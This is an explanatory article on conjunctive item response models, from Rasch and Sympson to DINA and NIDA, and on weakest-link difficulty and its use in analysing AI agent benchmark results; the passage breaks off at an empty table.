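# Conjunctive Item Response Models and Weakest-Link Task Difficulty

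## What is an item response model, and what makes one conjunctive?

An item response model is a statistical model that predicts a respondent's success on an item from the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty. The respondent might be a pupil answering an exam question or an AI system attempting a programming task. Psychometricians, the statisticians of mental testing, developed these models from the 1950s onward, and large exams such as the SAT rely on them. Most such models give each item a single overall difficulty. A conjunctive item response model divides the item into components, which are the separate skills or subtasks it requires, and the respondent succeeds only by getting every component right. Strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another, so one component far beyond the respondent's ability is enough to make the attempt fail.

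### Ability and difficulty

The data form a table with a row for each respondent, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. An older approach, classical test theory, dealt with the respondent's total score, which it split into a "true" score and random error. Item response models, as Sijtsma and Junker (2006) recount in *Item Response Theory*, grew out of attempts to explain the individual answers. The simplest of them, the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, puts the chance of success at

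P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the respondent's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% one unit above the difficulty, 88% two units above it, and 27% one unit below it. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and analysts often set the average ability to zero. They fit the model by looking for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable.

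Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, fitted a Rasch model to results from eleven AI systems that attempted each of 250 software-security repairs four times. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success was 77% for the strongest tier of systems, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the weakest, which puts neighboring tiers about three quarters of a unit apart in ability. Because every system attempted every task equally often, the estimated abilities ranked the systems in the same order as their pass rates, but the model added a common scale for systems and tasks.

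Many analysts also give each item a discrimination parameter a, which makes the chance σ(a(θ − b)). The larger a is, the more sharply the item separates respondents just above its difficulty from those just below it. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) prefers this model to the Rasch model because safety questions differ widely in how sharply they separate one language model from another.

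### How an agent benchmark produces the table

In an agent benchmark, the respondent is an AI agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that runs the model and gives it tools and instructions. The agent works on a task by itself, and a program then checks the result, for instance by running tests on the code. One attempt by one agent at one task is a run. An agent's behavior varies between runs, so evaluators repeat the attempt. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the evaluation organization METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made about eight runs for each pair of agent and task. For tasks with graded scores, they counted a run as a success if its score reached a threshold meant to represent human performance.

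Analysts differ in what they put into the table. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) kept a separate entry for every run when they reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For their main analysis in *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) recorded only the majority outcome of the repeated attempts on one of their coding benchmarks, so an agent that succeeds three times out of five gets the same entry as one that never fails. Tables also often have gaps, because nobody runs every agent on every task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) marks those cells as missing and fits the Rasch model to the rest.

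Each of METR's tasks also has a human time, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Professionals do timed attempts at the task, and its human time is the geometric mean of their successful times. The examples in Kwa and colleagues' study range from three seconds, for picking the shell script out of four file names, to eight hours, for speeding up a financial program with custom GPU code. In the newer collection of 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian used, a task typically had about four timed attempts, but for 29% of the tasks an expert estimated the time because there were no usable timings. Human time also depends on who attempts the task. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

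The Rasch model estimates a task's difficulty, b, from respondents' successes and failures. A length-based model replaces b with the logarithm of human time, meaning how long the task takes people. The best-known product of such a model is the time horizon, the human time at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a common currency for very different tasks, but adds that AI systems quickly do some things that would take people extremely long, so human time cannot fully measure difficulty.

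### Adding abilities or multiplying chances

A single ability is often too crude. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the example of the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A learner has to handle fractions and has to solve equations, and a learner with only one of the two skills cannot finish. Suppose, then, that each respondent has K abilities, θ₁ to θ_K. A compensatory model adds them up:

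P = σ(a₁θ₁ + … + a_Kθ_K − d).

The weights a₁ to a_K express how much the item draws on each ability, and d is the difficulty of the item as a whole. A conjunctive model multiplies instead:

P = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × … × σ(a_K(θ_K − b_K)).

Each component has its own difficulty and chance of success, and the chance of solving the item is the product of those chances. Psychometricians more often call this form "noncompensatory" than "conjunctive."

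Ge and colleagues model an agent's ability as the sum of the language model's ability and the scaffold's ability. This makes their model compensatory, because a good enough scaffold can offset any weakness in the language model.

An example with two agents shows how much the forms can differ. Agent A has an ability of 2 in the first skill and −1 in the second, while agent B has 0.5 in both. The task requires both skills, each at difficulty 0, and all weights are 1.

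| Abilities | Compensatory | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| A: (2, −1) | σ(1) = 0.73 | 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 |
| B: (0.5, 0.5) | σ(1) = 0.73 | 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.39 |
| A with its strong skill one unit higher: (3, −1) | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.95 × 0.27 = 0.26 |
| A with its weak skill one unit higher: (2, 0) | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44 |

The compensatory model ties A and B because each agent's abilities sum to 1. Its probabilities are higher than the conjunctive model's, but this means little, since an analyst fitting it to real results would raise d until the overall level matched. No value of d would separate the two agents, whereas the conjunctive model puts B well ahead. The lower rows show the effect of improving each skill. Adding a unit to either skill raises A's chance equally in the compensatory model, but in the conjunctive model a unit of the weak skill raises it from 0.24 to 0.44 and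 a unit of the strong skill raises it only to 0.26. However strong A's first skill becomes, A's chance of success never exceeds 0.27, its chance on the second component. The strong skill still compensates a little for the weak one, so the model is also called "partially compensatory".

Giving the second skill more weight could put B ahead in the compensatory model too. But it would also put an agent with A's abilities reversed, (−1, 2), ahead of A, even though the two are equal in the conjunctive model.

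An agent whose abilities match the difficulties of both components has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of succeeding at the task. To have an even chance, it needs each ability to be about 0.88 above the corresponding difficulty, so component difficulties can't be interpreted in the same way as the difficulty of a whole task.

A benchmark can also score conjunctively without needing a conjunctive model. In CWE-bench, a repair passes only if it blocks the attack and leaves the software's existing functions intact. The grader scores each requirement 0 or 1 and multiplies the two scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues nevertheless fitted one ability per agent, which can work well if the agents that are good at blocking attacks are also good at keeping software working. Separate abilities matter mainly when an agent's abilities are as uneven as A's.

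### Local independence and the Q-matrix

Multiplying chances is legitimate only if the outcomes are independent. Item response models rest on a specific version of this, local independence: given the abilities and difficulties, one outcome carries no further information about another. In symbols, for J items,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, X_J = x_J | θ) = P(X₁ = x₁ | θ) × … × P(X_J = x_J | θ).

Across the whole table the results still correlate, because strong respondents pass many items. The assumption is that ability accounts for all of that correlation. Sijtsma and Junker note that this assumption fails when respondents learn during the test or have special knowledge of some items beyond what θ covers. Several questions about the same short story can also violate it.

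Agent data depart from the independence assumption in other ways. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and results within a family are correlated. Repeated runs by one agent on one task are correlated too, because ability and difficulty don't capture everything that affects how that agent does on that task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence (cited in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). They call the independence assumption behind the simpler fits "certainly wrong", but add that the fitted success curves may still be right. Their fullest model lets runs by the same agent on the same task correlate.

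A conjunctive model also needs independence between the components within each item, and for agents this assumption looks more fragile than independence between items. An agent that misreads a file early on may carry the mistake into every later step, so that failures cluster. If it notices the mistake and repairs it, the failed component has not caused the task to fail, and the conjunctive rule is wrong for that task unless the analyst counts the repair as part of the component.

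The analyst also has to specify which components each item requires. The usual device is a Q-matrix, a table of items by skills with a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. Fan, Bialo and Li (2026), in *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, reproduce one for a reading test of 20 items, of which these are four:

| Item | Vocabulary | Syntax | Extracting explicit information | Connecting and synthesizing | Making inferences |
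|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a conjunctive model the chance of solving item 15 is a product of three factors, and for item 2 there is only one.

Fan and colleagues stress that a Q-matrix is a hypothesis, and their results show how unreliable one can be. They asked several AI systems to fill in a Q-matrix and measured agreement with the validated version on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best system scored 0.63 in May 2025, higher than all four human experts, but its successor scored only 0.42 in January 2026, lower than all of them.

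*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger Q-matrix for language-model benchmarks, with 9,523 items and 100 skills, by having a language model list the skills for each question. Human annotators accepted 83.6% of the 780 assignments they checked. This check could catch skills listed in error but not skills left out, and in a conjunctive model each omitted skill removes a factor from the product. A Q-matrix also does not make a model conjunctive by itself. *SkillEval* passes the listed skills to a neural network that can combine them in many ways, as long as more skill never lowers the chance of success.

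### Too long, or too hard in one place?

AI agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. One explanation is that a longer task has more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* points to another explanation, that a longer task is also more likely to contain a particularly hard subtask.

Overall success rates can hide whether an agent's risk of failure is spread across many steps or concentrated in one. An agent with a 93% chance on each of ten independent steps completes the task 48% of the time. So does an agent with a 99% chance on nine steps and 53% on the tenth. Raising one step to 99% lifts the first agent's success rate to only about 52%, while raising the weak step to 99% lifts the second agent's to 90%. The distinction therefore matters for improving an agent and for predicting how soon it will manage longer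 work. A plot of success against the time tasks take humans is not enough to tell the cases apart, since Zhao proves that quite different patterns of risk within tasks can produce the same curve.

To test such explanations, researchers fit rival statistical models to the same table, but extra parameters almost always improve the fit. Cross-validation corrects for this by fitting each model to part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses all the data and adds 2 points per parameter to each model's misfit score, and the lowest total is best. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, so it favors simple models more strongly in large tables. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use all three methods in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* to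 compare compensatory and conjunctive models of planning skill.

Cross-validation tests predictions about familiar agents on familiar tasks if scattered cells are held back, and predictions about new tasks if whole tasks are held back. Cross-validation and BIC can also disagree. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) found that item response models richer than the Rasch model had better BIC but made worse predictions for held-back cells in three of four categories of test items. The answers came from only nine language models, which is very little data for estimating several parameters per item.

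## How do the conjunctive models turn component skills into a chance of success?

A conjunctive model has at least one difficulty for every component of every item, but an ordinary test records only whether the respondent got the whole item right. All the models in this family combine the chances of success on each component in roughly the same way. They differ in where they get information about the components, and in whether they treat a skill as a matter of degree or as something a respondent either has or lacks.

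### Sympson's product and Whitely's subtasks

The psychometrician James Sympson published one of the earliest versions in 1978. For an item j with K components, it puts the chance of success at

P = c_j + (1 − c_j) × σ(1.7a_j1(θ₁ − b_j1)) × … × σ(1.7a_jK(θ_K − b_jK)).

The abilities θ, difficulties b and discriminations a are as before, and the constant 1.7 only rescales the logistic curve so that it nearly matches the normal curve of older models. The new parameter, c_j, is the chance of getting the item right with none of the skills, for instance by guessing at random. It might be 0.25 on a question with four options. In the earlier example, the agent with abilities of 2 and −1 had a 0.24 chance on a task with two components. With c_j = 0.25, that chance becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.43. Random guessing almost never produces a working program, so c_j would be near zero for many agent tasks.

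Sympson's model uses the ordinary item scores. With two components, it already has five parameters per item, and the scores can separate the two abilities only if some items depend mostly on one skill and some mostly on the other.

Susan Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, simplified the formula and asked for more data. Her multicomponent latent trait model (MLTM) of 1980 has no floor and no discriminations, which leaves a Rasch model for each component:

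P = σ(θ₁ − b_j1) × … × σ(θ_K − b_jK).

Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, define each factor as the chance of completing a component given that the preceding one was completed correctly. The chance that two things both happen always equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, so multiplying these factors assumes very little. The model does assume that the item requires every component, and that each conditional chance depends on just one ability and one difficulty. It is therefore wrong if skill at the first step still helps with the second after the first has gone right.

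Whitely's experiment followed the same logic. People first answered ordinary verbal analogies, such as "bird is to nest as bee is to …". Later they did two subtasks built from the same items. In one, they saw the analogy without the answer options and had to state the rule behind it. In the other, they were given the correct rule and had to pick the option that fitted it. Supplying the rule let everyone start the second subtask as if they had completed the first component, even people who could not have found the rule themselves. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to start it partway through a task with the earlier work done correctly.

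### When the subtasks and the whole item disagree

Some people pass both subtasks and still fail the item, and others solve the item after failing a subtask. In 1984 Embretson dealt with this by adding two parameters that link the components to the whole. Let C be the product of the component chances. Then

P = u × C + g × (1 − C),

where u is the chance of solving the item when every component has succeeded, and g is the chance of solving it when at least one has failed. (Embretson and Yang write a for u, but a already stands for discrimination here.) The chance of failing although all components succeeded is therefore 1 − u. With u = 1 and g = 0 the formula is the plain product again.

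If the same people have done the subtasks and the whole item, both parameters can be estimated by counting. Embretson and Yang demonstrated this on simulated answers from 2,000 respondents to 15 items with two components each:

| Subtasks | Item solved | Item failed | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 8,610 | 4,910 | 64% |
| Only the first passed | 2,241 | 5,179 | 30% |
| Only the second passed | 2,110 | 5,184 | 29% |
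| Both failed | 353 | 1,311 | 21% |

The top row gives u = 0.64, and pooling the other three gives g = 0.29. In the simulation, the items required no third skill that the subtasks had missed, and respondents did not often find a way around a failed component, but researchers who got these estimates in a real study could easily conclude both. The simulation drew the outcome of the whole item separately from the outcomes of the subtasks, using the same abilities, so a respondent could be lucky on one occasion and unlucky on the other. Respondents who passed both subtasks did better on the whole item only because they were more able on average. Estimates of u and g from separate occasions therefore mix flaws in the theory of the components with variation between attempts. The same caution would apply to agents, which also vary between runs.

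The analyst can also skip the linking parameters and fit the subtask and whole-item scores together. Each item then contributes three scores per respondent, one for each subtask and one for the whole item, and the formula for a subtask leaves out the other component's factor. In the simulation, abilities estimated this way correlated 0.93 with the true ones, compared with 0.91 when Embretson and Yang used the subtasks alone. Most of the information was already in the subtask scores, and the whole-item scores added a little more.

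### Varying the items instead of splitting them

Splitting every item into subtasks is laborious, and many existing data sets have no subtask scores. Researchers can instead build items whose complexity varies in known ways. *Confirmatory Analyses of Componential Test Structure Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Janssen and De Boeck, 1999) describes the first approach as manipulating the tasks and the second as manipulating the items. Subtasks give respondents different instructions for the same material, whereas a complexity design keeps the instructions the same and the analyst infers the components from which kinds of items become harder.

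Embretson's 1984 work also supplied a model for this, the general component latent trait model (GLTM). It keeps the product but predicts each component's difficulty from scored features of the item:

b_jk = w_k0 + w_k1q_jk1 + … + w_kMq_jkM.

Here q_jkm is item j's score on feature m of component k, w_km is the weight of that feature, and w_k0 is a constant. In a reading test, for example, a respondent has to build a representation of the text and then decide on an answer. Embretson and Yang predict the difficulty of the first component from vocabulary and syntax, and the difficulty of the second from the inference the question requires and the amount of relevant text.

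The GLTM can use far fewer parameters. In the simulated data, three per component (two weights and a constant) replaced 15 separate difficulties. But the features accounted for only part of the differences between items. The fit index Embretson and Yang used, which behaves like a correlation between predicted and actual difficulties, was 0.76 for one component and 0.60 for the other. The model with separate difficulties fitted significantly better for both. The GLTM also underestimated how much respondents differed, because its predicted difficulties covered too narrow a range. It estimated ability variances of 0.69 and 0.55, when the true value was 1.

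### Treating the component outcomes as hidden

Eric Maris's 1995 conjunctive Rasch model has the same product of Rasch factors as Whitely's, but it treats the component outcomes as latent responses. These are right-or-wrong outcomes that exist for every attempt but need not be observed. The item score is 1 if all the latent responses are 1. Treating the outcomes as latent makes fitting the model a missing-data problem. A standard method for such problems, the EM algorithm, alternates between estimating the hidden outcomes from the current parameters and re-estimating the parameters from those outcomes.

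Treating the component outcomes as hidden doesn't identify the skills behind them. An analyst can fit Maris's model to item scores alone, yet Janssen and De Boeck list it among the models that need subtask data. Both descriptions make sense. The algorithm can find two factors whose product fits the scores, but the analyst needs other information, such as subtask data or strong restrictions on the difficulties, to tell that one factor is rule-finding and the other is choosing an answer.

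Embretson used such restrictions in 1995 on the Abstract Reasoning Test, which consists of matrix puzzles. Earlier studies had shown that the number and level of the rules in a puzzle predicted its difficulty well. She attributed that part of the difficulty to working memory, and assumed that a second component, general control of one's thinking, was equally hard in every puzzle. Roughly, a respondent who fails mainly on puzzles with many rules gets a low score for working memory, while one who fails evenly across puzzles gets a low score for control. The two estimated abilities correlated differently with other tests, which supports treating them as separate. Embretson and McCollam applied the same method to a spatial test in 2000 and found that both abilities declined substantially with age. But this interpretation depends heavily on control being equally hard in every puzzle. If control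 is harder in puzzles with many rules, some failures of control will count as failures of memory.

By 2006, Yang and Embretson also had an experimental method that needed neither subtasks nor such restrictions. On the simulated data, its ability estimates correlated about 0.82 with the true values. The estimate of the first ability also correlated 0.19 with the second, although the two true abilities were unrelated. The conditions favored the method, because the abilities were independent and Embretson and Yang had chosen items with moderate to strong differences between their component difficulties. The free statistics package mirt now includes the product model, which reduces to Whitely's when the user makes the slopes equal across items. The package also handles Embretson's general model.

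Robert Jannarone's conjunctive models of 1986 put the product in a different place. Instead of multiplying chances, they multiply scores. For two items with scores x₁ and x₂, a simple version makes the chance of each pair of scores proportional to

exp[(θ₁ − b₁)x₁ + (θ₁ − b₂)x₂ + (θ₂ − b₁₂)x₁x₂].

The last term contributes only if both answers are right. The ability θ₂ therefore concerns joint success, beyond what θ₁ would predict for each answer. The model deliberately drops local independence. That could be realistic for a task where an early success reveals something useful later, but it means one can no longer multiply separate chances of success to get the chance of both.

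### An application: finding synonyms

A series of studies in Leuven applied these methods to the task of producing a synonym. The researchers supposed that this task has two components, generating candidate words and evaluating whether they really mean the same. They tested this with a full task and two subtasks, originally in Dutch. For the word "foggy", the full task was to give a true synonym. In the generation subtask, people listed all the words that came to mind while searching for one. In the evaluation subtask, they chose the synonym from "damp", "cloudy", "blurred" and "hazy". The wrong options came from the words that people had most often listed in the generation subtask, so the choice resembled the one they would face when producing a synonym themselves.

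Maris fitted a conjunctive model with these two components, and it matched the synonym answers well. Success at generation mattered far more for solving the items than success at evaluation, a difference that a total score would not show. So training people to judge synonyms better would do little to help them solve the typical item.

Other results suggest that the two components are real skills. Generation ability was related mainly to verbal fluency, and evaluation ability mainly to verbal comprehension. Both subtasks were easier when the stimulus word was close in meaning and use to its synonym, but only generation was easier for words that readily evoked images, contexts and associations.

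In their later analysis, Janssen and De Boeck found that the generation subtask also involved some evaluation, presumably because people drop poor candidates before writing them down, and that the two abilities were highly correlated. They also found that models in which the components' weights differed between items fitted clearly better than models with equal weights. Whitely's and Maris's models have no such weights. Compensatory and conjunctive versions fitted about equally well, so the evidence for two components is much stronger than the evidence for multiplying their probabilities of success.

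### When items differ in the components they need

Every analogy requires a rule and a choice, but the questions in a school mathematics test don't all require the same things. Embretson and Yang (2013), in *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, adapted the MLTM to such tests. The central change is easy to write if q_jk stands for item j's entry for component k in the Q-matrix:

P = σ(θ₁ − b_j1)^q_j1 × … × σ(θ_K − b_jK)^q_jK.

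Any number to the power of 0 is 1, so a component that the item doesn't require drops out of the product. The diagnostic version, MLTM-D, also arranges the skills in two levels, with narrower attributes inside the broad components. A teacher could then learn which broad area a pupil is weak in and which part of it causes the trouble. *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* illustrates this with a large-scale test of mathematics achievement, and suggests that the model may suit tests with such varied items better than latent class models, which sort respondents into groups according to the skills they have.

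Items with different components also make it easier to separate abilities. If some items require only fractions, others only equations, and the rest both, the single-component items serve as subtasks, and nobody has to write separate ones. A benchmark for agents that mixes simple and composite tasks could offer the same advantage if the simple tasks exercise the same skills as the composite ones.

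### Skills that are present or absent

DINA and NIDA are the best-known conjunctive latent class models. Both describe a respondent by a list of zeros and ones, with α_k = 1 if the respondent has skill k. In *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, Junker and Sijtsma (2001) call them discrete counterparts of the MLTM.

DINA stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate." The model first checks whether the respondent has every skill that item j requires:

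ξ_j = α₁^q_j1 × … × α_K^q_jK.

This product is 1 if the respondent has every required skill and 0 otherwise. The chance of success is 1 − s_j if ξ_j = 1, and g_j if ξ_j = 0. The slip rate s_j is the chance of failing the item with all the required skills, and the guess rate g_j is the chance of solving it with at least one missing. The slip and guess rates resemble Embretson's 1 − u and g, but they are conditional on which skills a respondent has, whereas hers are conditional on which components succeeded on a particular occasion.

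NIDA ("noisy inputs, deterministic 'and' gate") puts the errors inside the components. A respondent who has skill k applies it correctly with chance 1 − s_k, and one who lacks it gets past that component anyway with chance g_k. The item comes out right only if every required component does:

A conjunctive model can calculate the chance of success on item j by multiplying the probabilities of applying each required skill correctly: P = r₁^q_j1 × … × r_K^q_jK. The exponent q_jk is 1 if the item requires skill k and 0 if it doesn't, so only required skills affect the product. If the person has skill k (α_k = 1), then r_k = 1 − s_k, where s_k is the probability of a slip in applying it. If the person lacks the skill (α_k = 0), then r_k = g_k, the probability of getting that part right by guessing.

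With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2 throughout, the two models give these chances on an item that requires three skills:

| Required skills the respondent has | DINA | NIDA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

In DINA, a respondent who lacks one of an item's three required skills has the same chance of success as one who lacks all three. In NIDA, each additional missing skill lowers the chance further. Even a respondent with all the skills does worse on items with more components, because there are more chances to slip.

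The names "slip" and "guess" can mislead. Junker and Sijtsma point out that real slips and guesses may be the least important causes of these errors. The item may be badly worded, the Q-matrix may omit a skill, or the respondent may have solved the problem another way. So a high guess rate on an agent task could mean that the task has a shortcut.

Junker and Sijtsma's example is a study by Sijtsma and Verweij of 417 schoolchildren. The children saw neighboring pairs from an ordered series of objects, then had to work out the relation between two objects they hadn't seen together. For example, if stick A is shorter than B, and B is shorter than C, then A is shorter than C. The nine tasks combined three kinds of comparison with series of three, four or five objects. Junker and Sijtsma proposed six skills: reasoning about length, reasoning about size, reasoning about weight, keeping the first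 two premises in mind, handling a third premise, and handling a fourth.

A Rasch model fitted well to the six tasks and 382 children that remained after the removal of tasks and children with no successes. A version fitted to all nine tasks gave these difficulties:

| Objects in the series | Stick length | Disk size | Ball weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.38 | −1.78 | −3.40 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 12.60 | 3.95 |
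| 5 | 6.06 | 12.40 | 8.07 |

The two values above 12 are weak evidence of difficulty because no child got credit on those tasks. The disks differed so visibly that children could answer some of the questions by looking, but only answers reached by deduction received credit.

The Rasch model fit the scores well with one ability per child and one difficulty per task, even though the tasks have an obvious conjunctive structure. But a teacher can't tell from a child's Rasch ability whether the child struggles with weight or with holding a third premise in mind, and Junker and Sijtsma want the skill-based models to make that distinction.

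A series of three objects had one question, a series of four had two, and a series of five had three. Children got credit for a task only if they answered all its questions correctly. Longer series therefore required more premises and also gave more opportunities for error, so their higher difficulty doesn't by itself show that the extra premises were the obstacle.

NIDA also cannot easily reproduce a reversal in the table. The ball task is easier than the stick task with three objects but harder with four or five. NIDA assigns slip and guess rates to skills rather than tasks, so switching from sticks to balls changes a given child's chance of success by the same factor however many objects there are. The model could produce the reversal only if the children who can handle extra premises were disproportionately those who can reason about length. DINA is more flexible because it gives each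 task its own two error rates, 18 in all for the nine tasks, compared with 12 for NIDA's six skills.

Even with this freedom, DINA can't distinguish skills that the tasks fail to separate. Six skills allow 64 combinations, but all nine tasks require the first two premises, so a child who can't handle them should fail every task, whatever else the child can do. Likewise, the fourth premise makes no difference to a child who can't handle the third. In DINA the 64 combinations produce only 22 different patterns of expected success, and no amount of data from these tasks could separate combinations that share a pattern. NIDA can in principle distinguish more of them, because its guess rates let a child sometimes get past a missing skill, but the differences would be small if guesses are rare.

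The MLTM treats abilities as continuous, so an item can require more or less of the same skill, and a stronger respondent always has a better chance. The main difference in DINA and NIDA is that any two respondents who have all the required skills have the same chance, even if one is much better at them. This may suit a school subject in which pupils either know how to add fractions or don't. But a skill such as debugging ranges from fixing a typing error to tracing a fault through a large program, so the analyst would have to divide it into several skills or accept that the model ignores the differences.

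### How much trade-off does the product allow?

A respondent in DINA or NIDA cannot make up for a missing skill by being better at another, because each skill is either present or absent. Continuous abilities allow some compensation. On the earlier item with two components of difficulty 0, a respondent with an ability of 0.88 in each has an even chance of success. If the first ability rises to 2, the second needs to be only 0.27 to keep the chance even, and if the first rises to 3, the second needs to be only 0.10. However high the first ability rises, the second must stay above 0. In a compensatory model that also gives an even chance at 0.88 and 0.88, raising the first ability to 3 would let the second fall to −1.24, and raising the first further would let the second fall without limit.

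A little algebra shows where the trade-off comes from. Write z₁ and z₂ for the amounts by which the abilities exceed the difficulties. Then the product model gives

1/P = (1 + e^(−z₁)) × (1 + e^(−z₂)) = 1 + e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂) + e^(−(z₁ + z₂)).

The last term depends only on the sum of z₁ and z₂, just as a compensatory model does. Dropping it gives a stricter formula, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂)). To remove the trade-off altogether, one can use the smaller of the two chances, P = min(σ(z₁), σ(z₂)). The table keeps the second ability level with its difficulty and makes the first stronger:

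| z₁ | z₂ | Product | Without the mixed term | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The extra strength has no effect on the chance of success under the minimum. It raises the chance under the other two formulas, but never above 0.50.

Because of this remaining trade-off, some psychometricians call Sympson's model "partially noncompensatory." In 2020 Phil Chalmers, the developer of mirt, introduced "fully noncompensatory" models for right-or-wrong answers and for answers with several ordered grades. In a small set of simulations, he compared them with Sympson's model and an extension of it to graded answers. The two kinds fitted about equally well when each model was fitted to data it had generated. The fully noncompensatory models' estimates varied less from sample to sample and had less bias, and he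 argues that researchers studying conjunctive processes should consider these models. This is a good reason to try them on small data sets, where unstable estimates do the most harm. The simulations don't show that real answers follow the stricter rule, since each model was fitted to data that followed its own rule.

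## When does the hardest component decide the outcome?

A conjunctive model does not by itself make a task about as hard as its hardest component. The product of the component chances can never exceed the smallest of them, because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 never raises the result. But it can lie far below, as in the second of these two tasks:

| Chances on the components | Product | Minimum |
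|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Twenty components at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

In the first task, the third component decides most outcomes. If the agent attempts all three components every time, 94% of its failed runs include a failure on the third. In the second task, no component is hard, but the agent fails almost two-thirds of the time because it must succeed at all twenty. Although both tasks are fully conjunctive, weakest-link difficulty describes only the first one well.

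### The strict minimum rule

The strict version of the weakest-link idea is the minimum formula described earlier, which sets P to the smallest of the component chances p₁ to p_K. It assumes that success on the weakest component guarantees success on all the others, whereas the product formula assumes that the components are independent. If the dependence between components is unknown, the chance of getting everything right can be anywhere from p₁ + … + p_K − (K − 1), or 0 if that is negative, up to the minimum. This range is 0.15 to 0.30 for the first task and 0 to 0.95 for the second. For example, if all twenty steps of the second task depend only on whether the agent has read one configuration file correctly, the agent gets either all twenty right or all twenty wrong, and it solves the task 95% of the time.

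For a task that requires every component, the minimum of the component scores is the highest possible probability of success. In the twenty-component task, the minimum is 0.95, but the actual probability may be 0.36. *Position* (2026), a paper on the interpretation of evaluation scores, calls the minimum the "conservative endpoint" of a family of rules for combining scores. That is true if the alternatives are averages, since no average is lower than the smallest score.

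The paper also points out that counting the same evidence twice doesn't change the minimum, which is an advantage when the listed components overlap. If a Q-matrix lists one skill under two names, and the agent's chance on that skill is 0.30, the product is 0.09 but the minimum is still 0.30. The paper's empirical support is weaker. It cites a 2024 finding by Jacovi and colleagues that the least confident step in a language model's reasoning predicts failure better than any average of the steps. But one weak step also sharply lowers the product, so this finding is evidence against averaging but doesn't favor the minimum over the product.

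### Which skill is worth improving?

The product form also shows how much an agent gains from improving each skill. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P = log σ(θ₁ − b₁) + … + log σ(θ_K − b_K).

Only one term contains θ_k. The slope of the logistic function σ(x) is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), and the slope of a logarithm is 1 divided by its argument, so

∂ log P / ∂θ_k = p_k(1 − p_k) / p_k = 1 − p_k.

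A small gain in an ability therefore raises P by a percentage proportional to the chance of failing that component, and the weakest component offers the largest gain. The first task, which starts at 0.26, shows the same pattern for a full unit of ability:

| Ability raised by one unit | 1 − p_k before the change | New chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| Component at 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.265 |
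| Component at 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.274 |
| Component at 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.460 |
| All three | – | 0.507 |

Improving only the weakest skill achieves most of what improving all three would. In the task with twenty components that each succeed with probability 0.95, adding one unit of ability on any one component raises the chance of success only from 0.36 to 0.37, but adding one unit on all of them raises it to 0.68. For that task, developers would do better to make the agent more reliable in general than to look for a particular skill to train.

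This ranking depends on the curves being equally steep. If components have different discriminations, the slope becomes a_k(1 − p_k). A component at 0.30 with a discrimination of 0.5 then has a slope of 0.35, while a component at 0.60 with a discrimination of 2 has a slope of 0.80, so the stronger component is the better one to work on. A unit of ability may also be much harder to gain in one skill than in another, and the formula does not include this difference.

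### When the minimum is a good approximation

The product of the component success chances equals the smallest chance times the product of the others. The smallest chance is therefore close to the full product, in relative terms, when the agent is nearly certain to succeed on every other component. If the chances of failing those other components add up to 0.10, the full product is at least 90% of the smallest chance.

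This is easier to satisfy with few components. One other component at 0.95 lowers the result by 5%, and nineteen of them lower it by 62%. Widely spread difficulties also help. Take a task with five components at evenly spaced difficulties, and an agent with the same ability in all five, exactly equal to the hardest difficulty:

| Gap between neighboring difficulties | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
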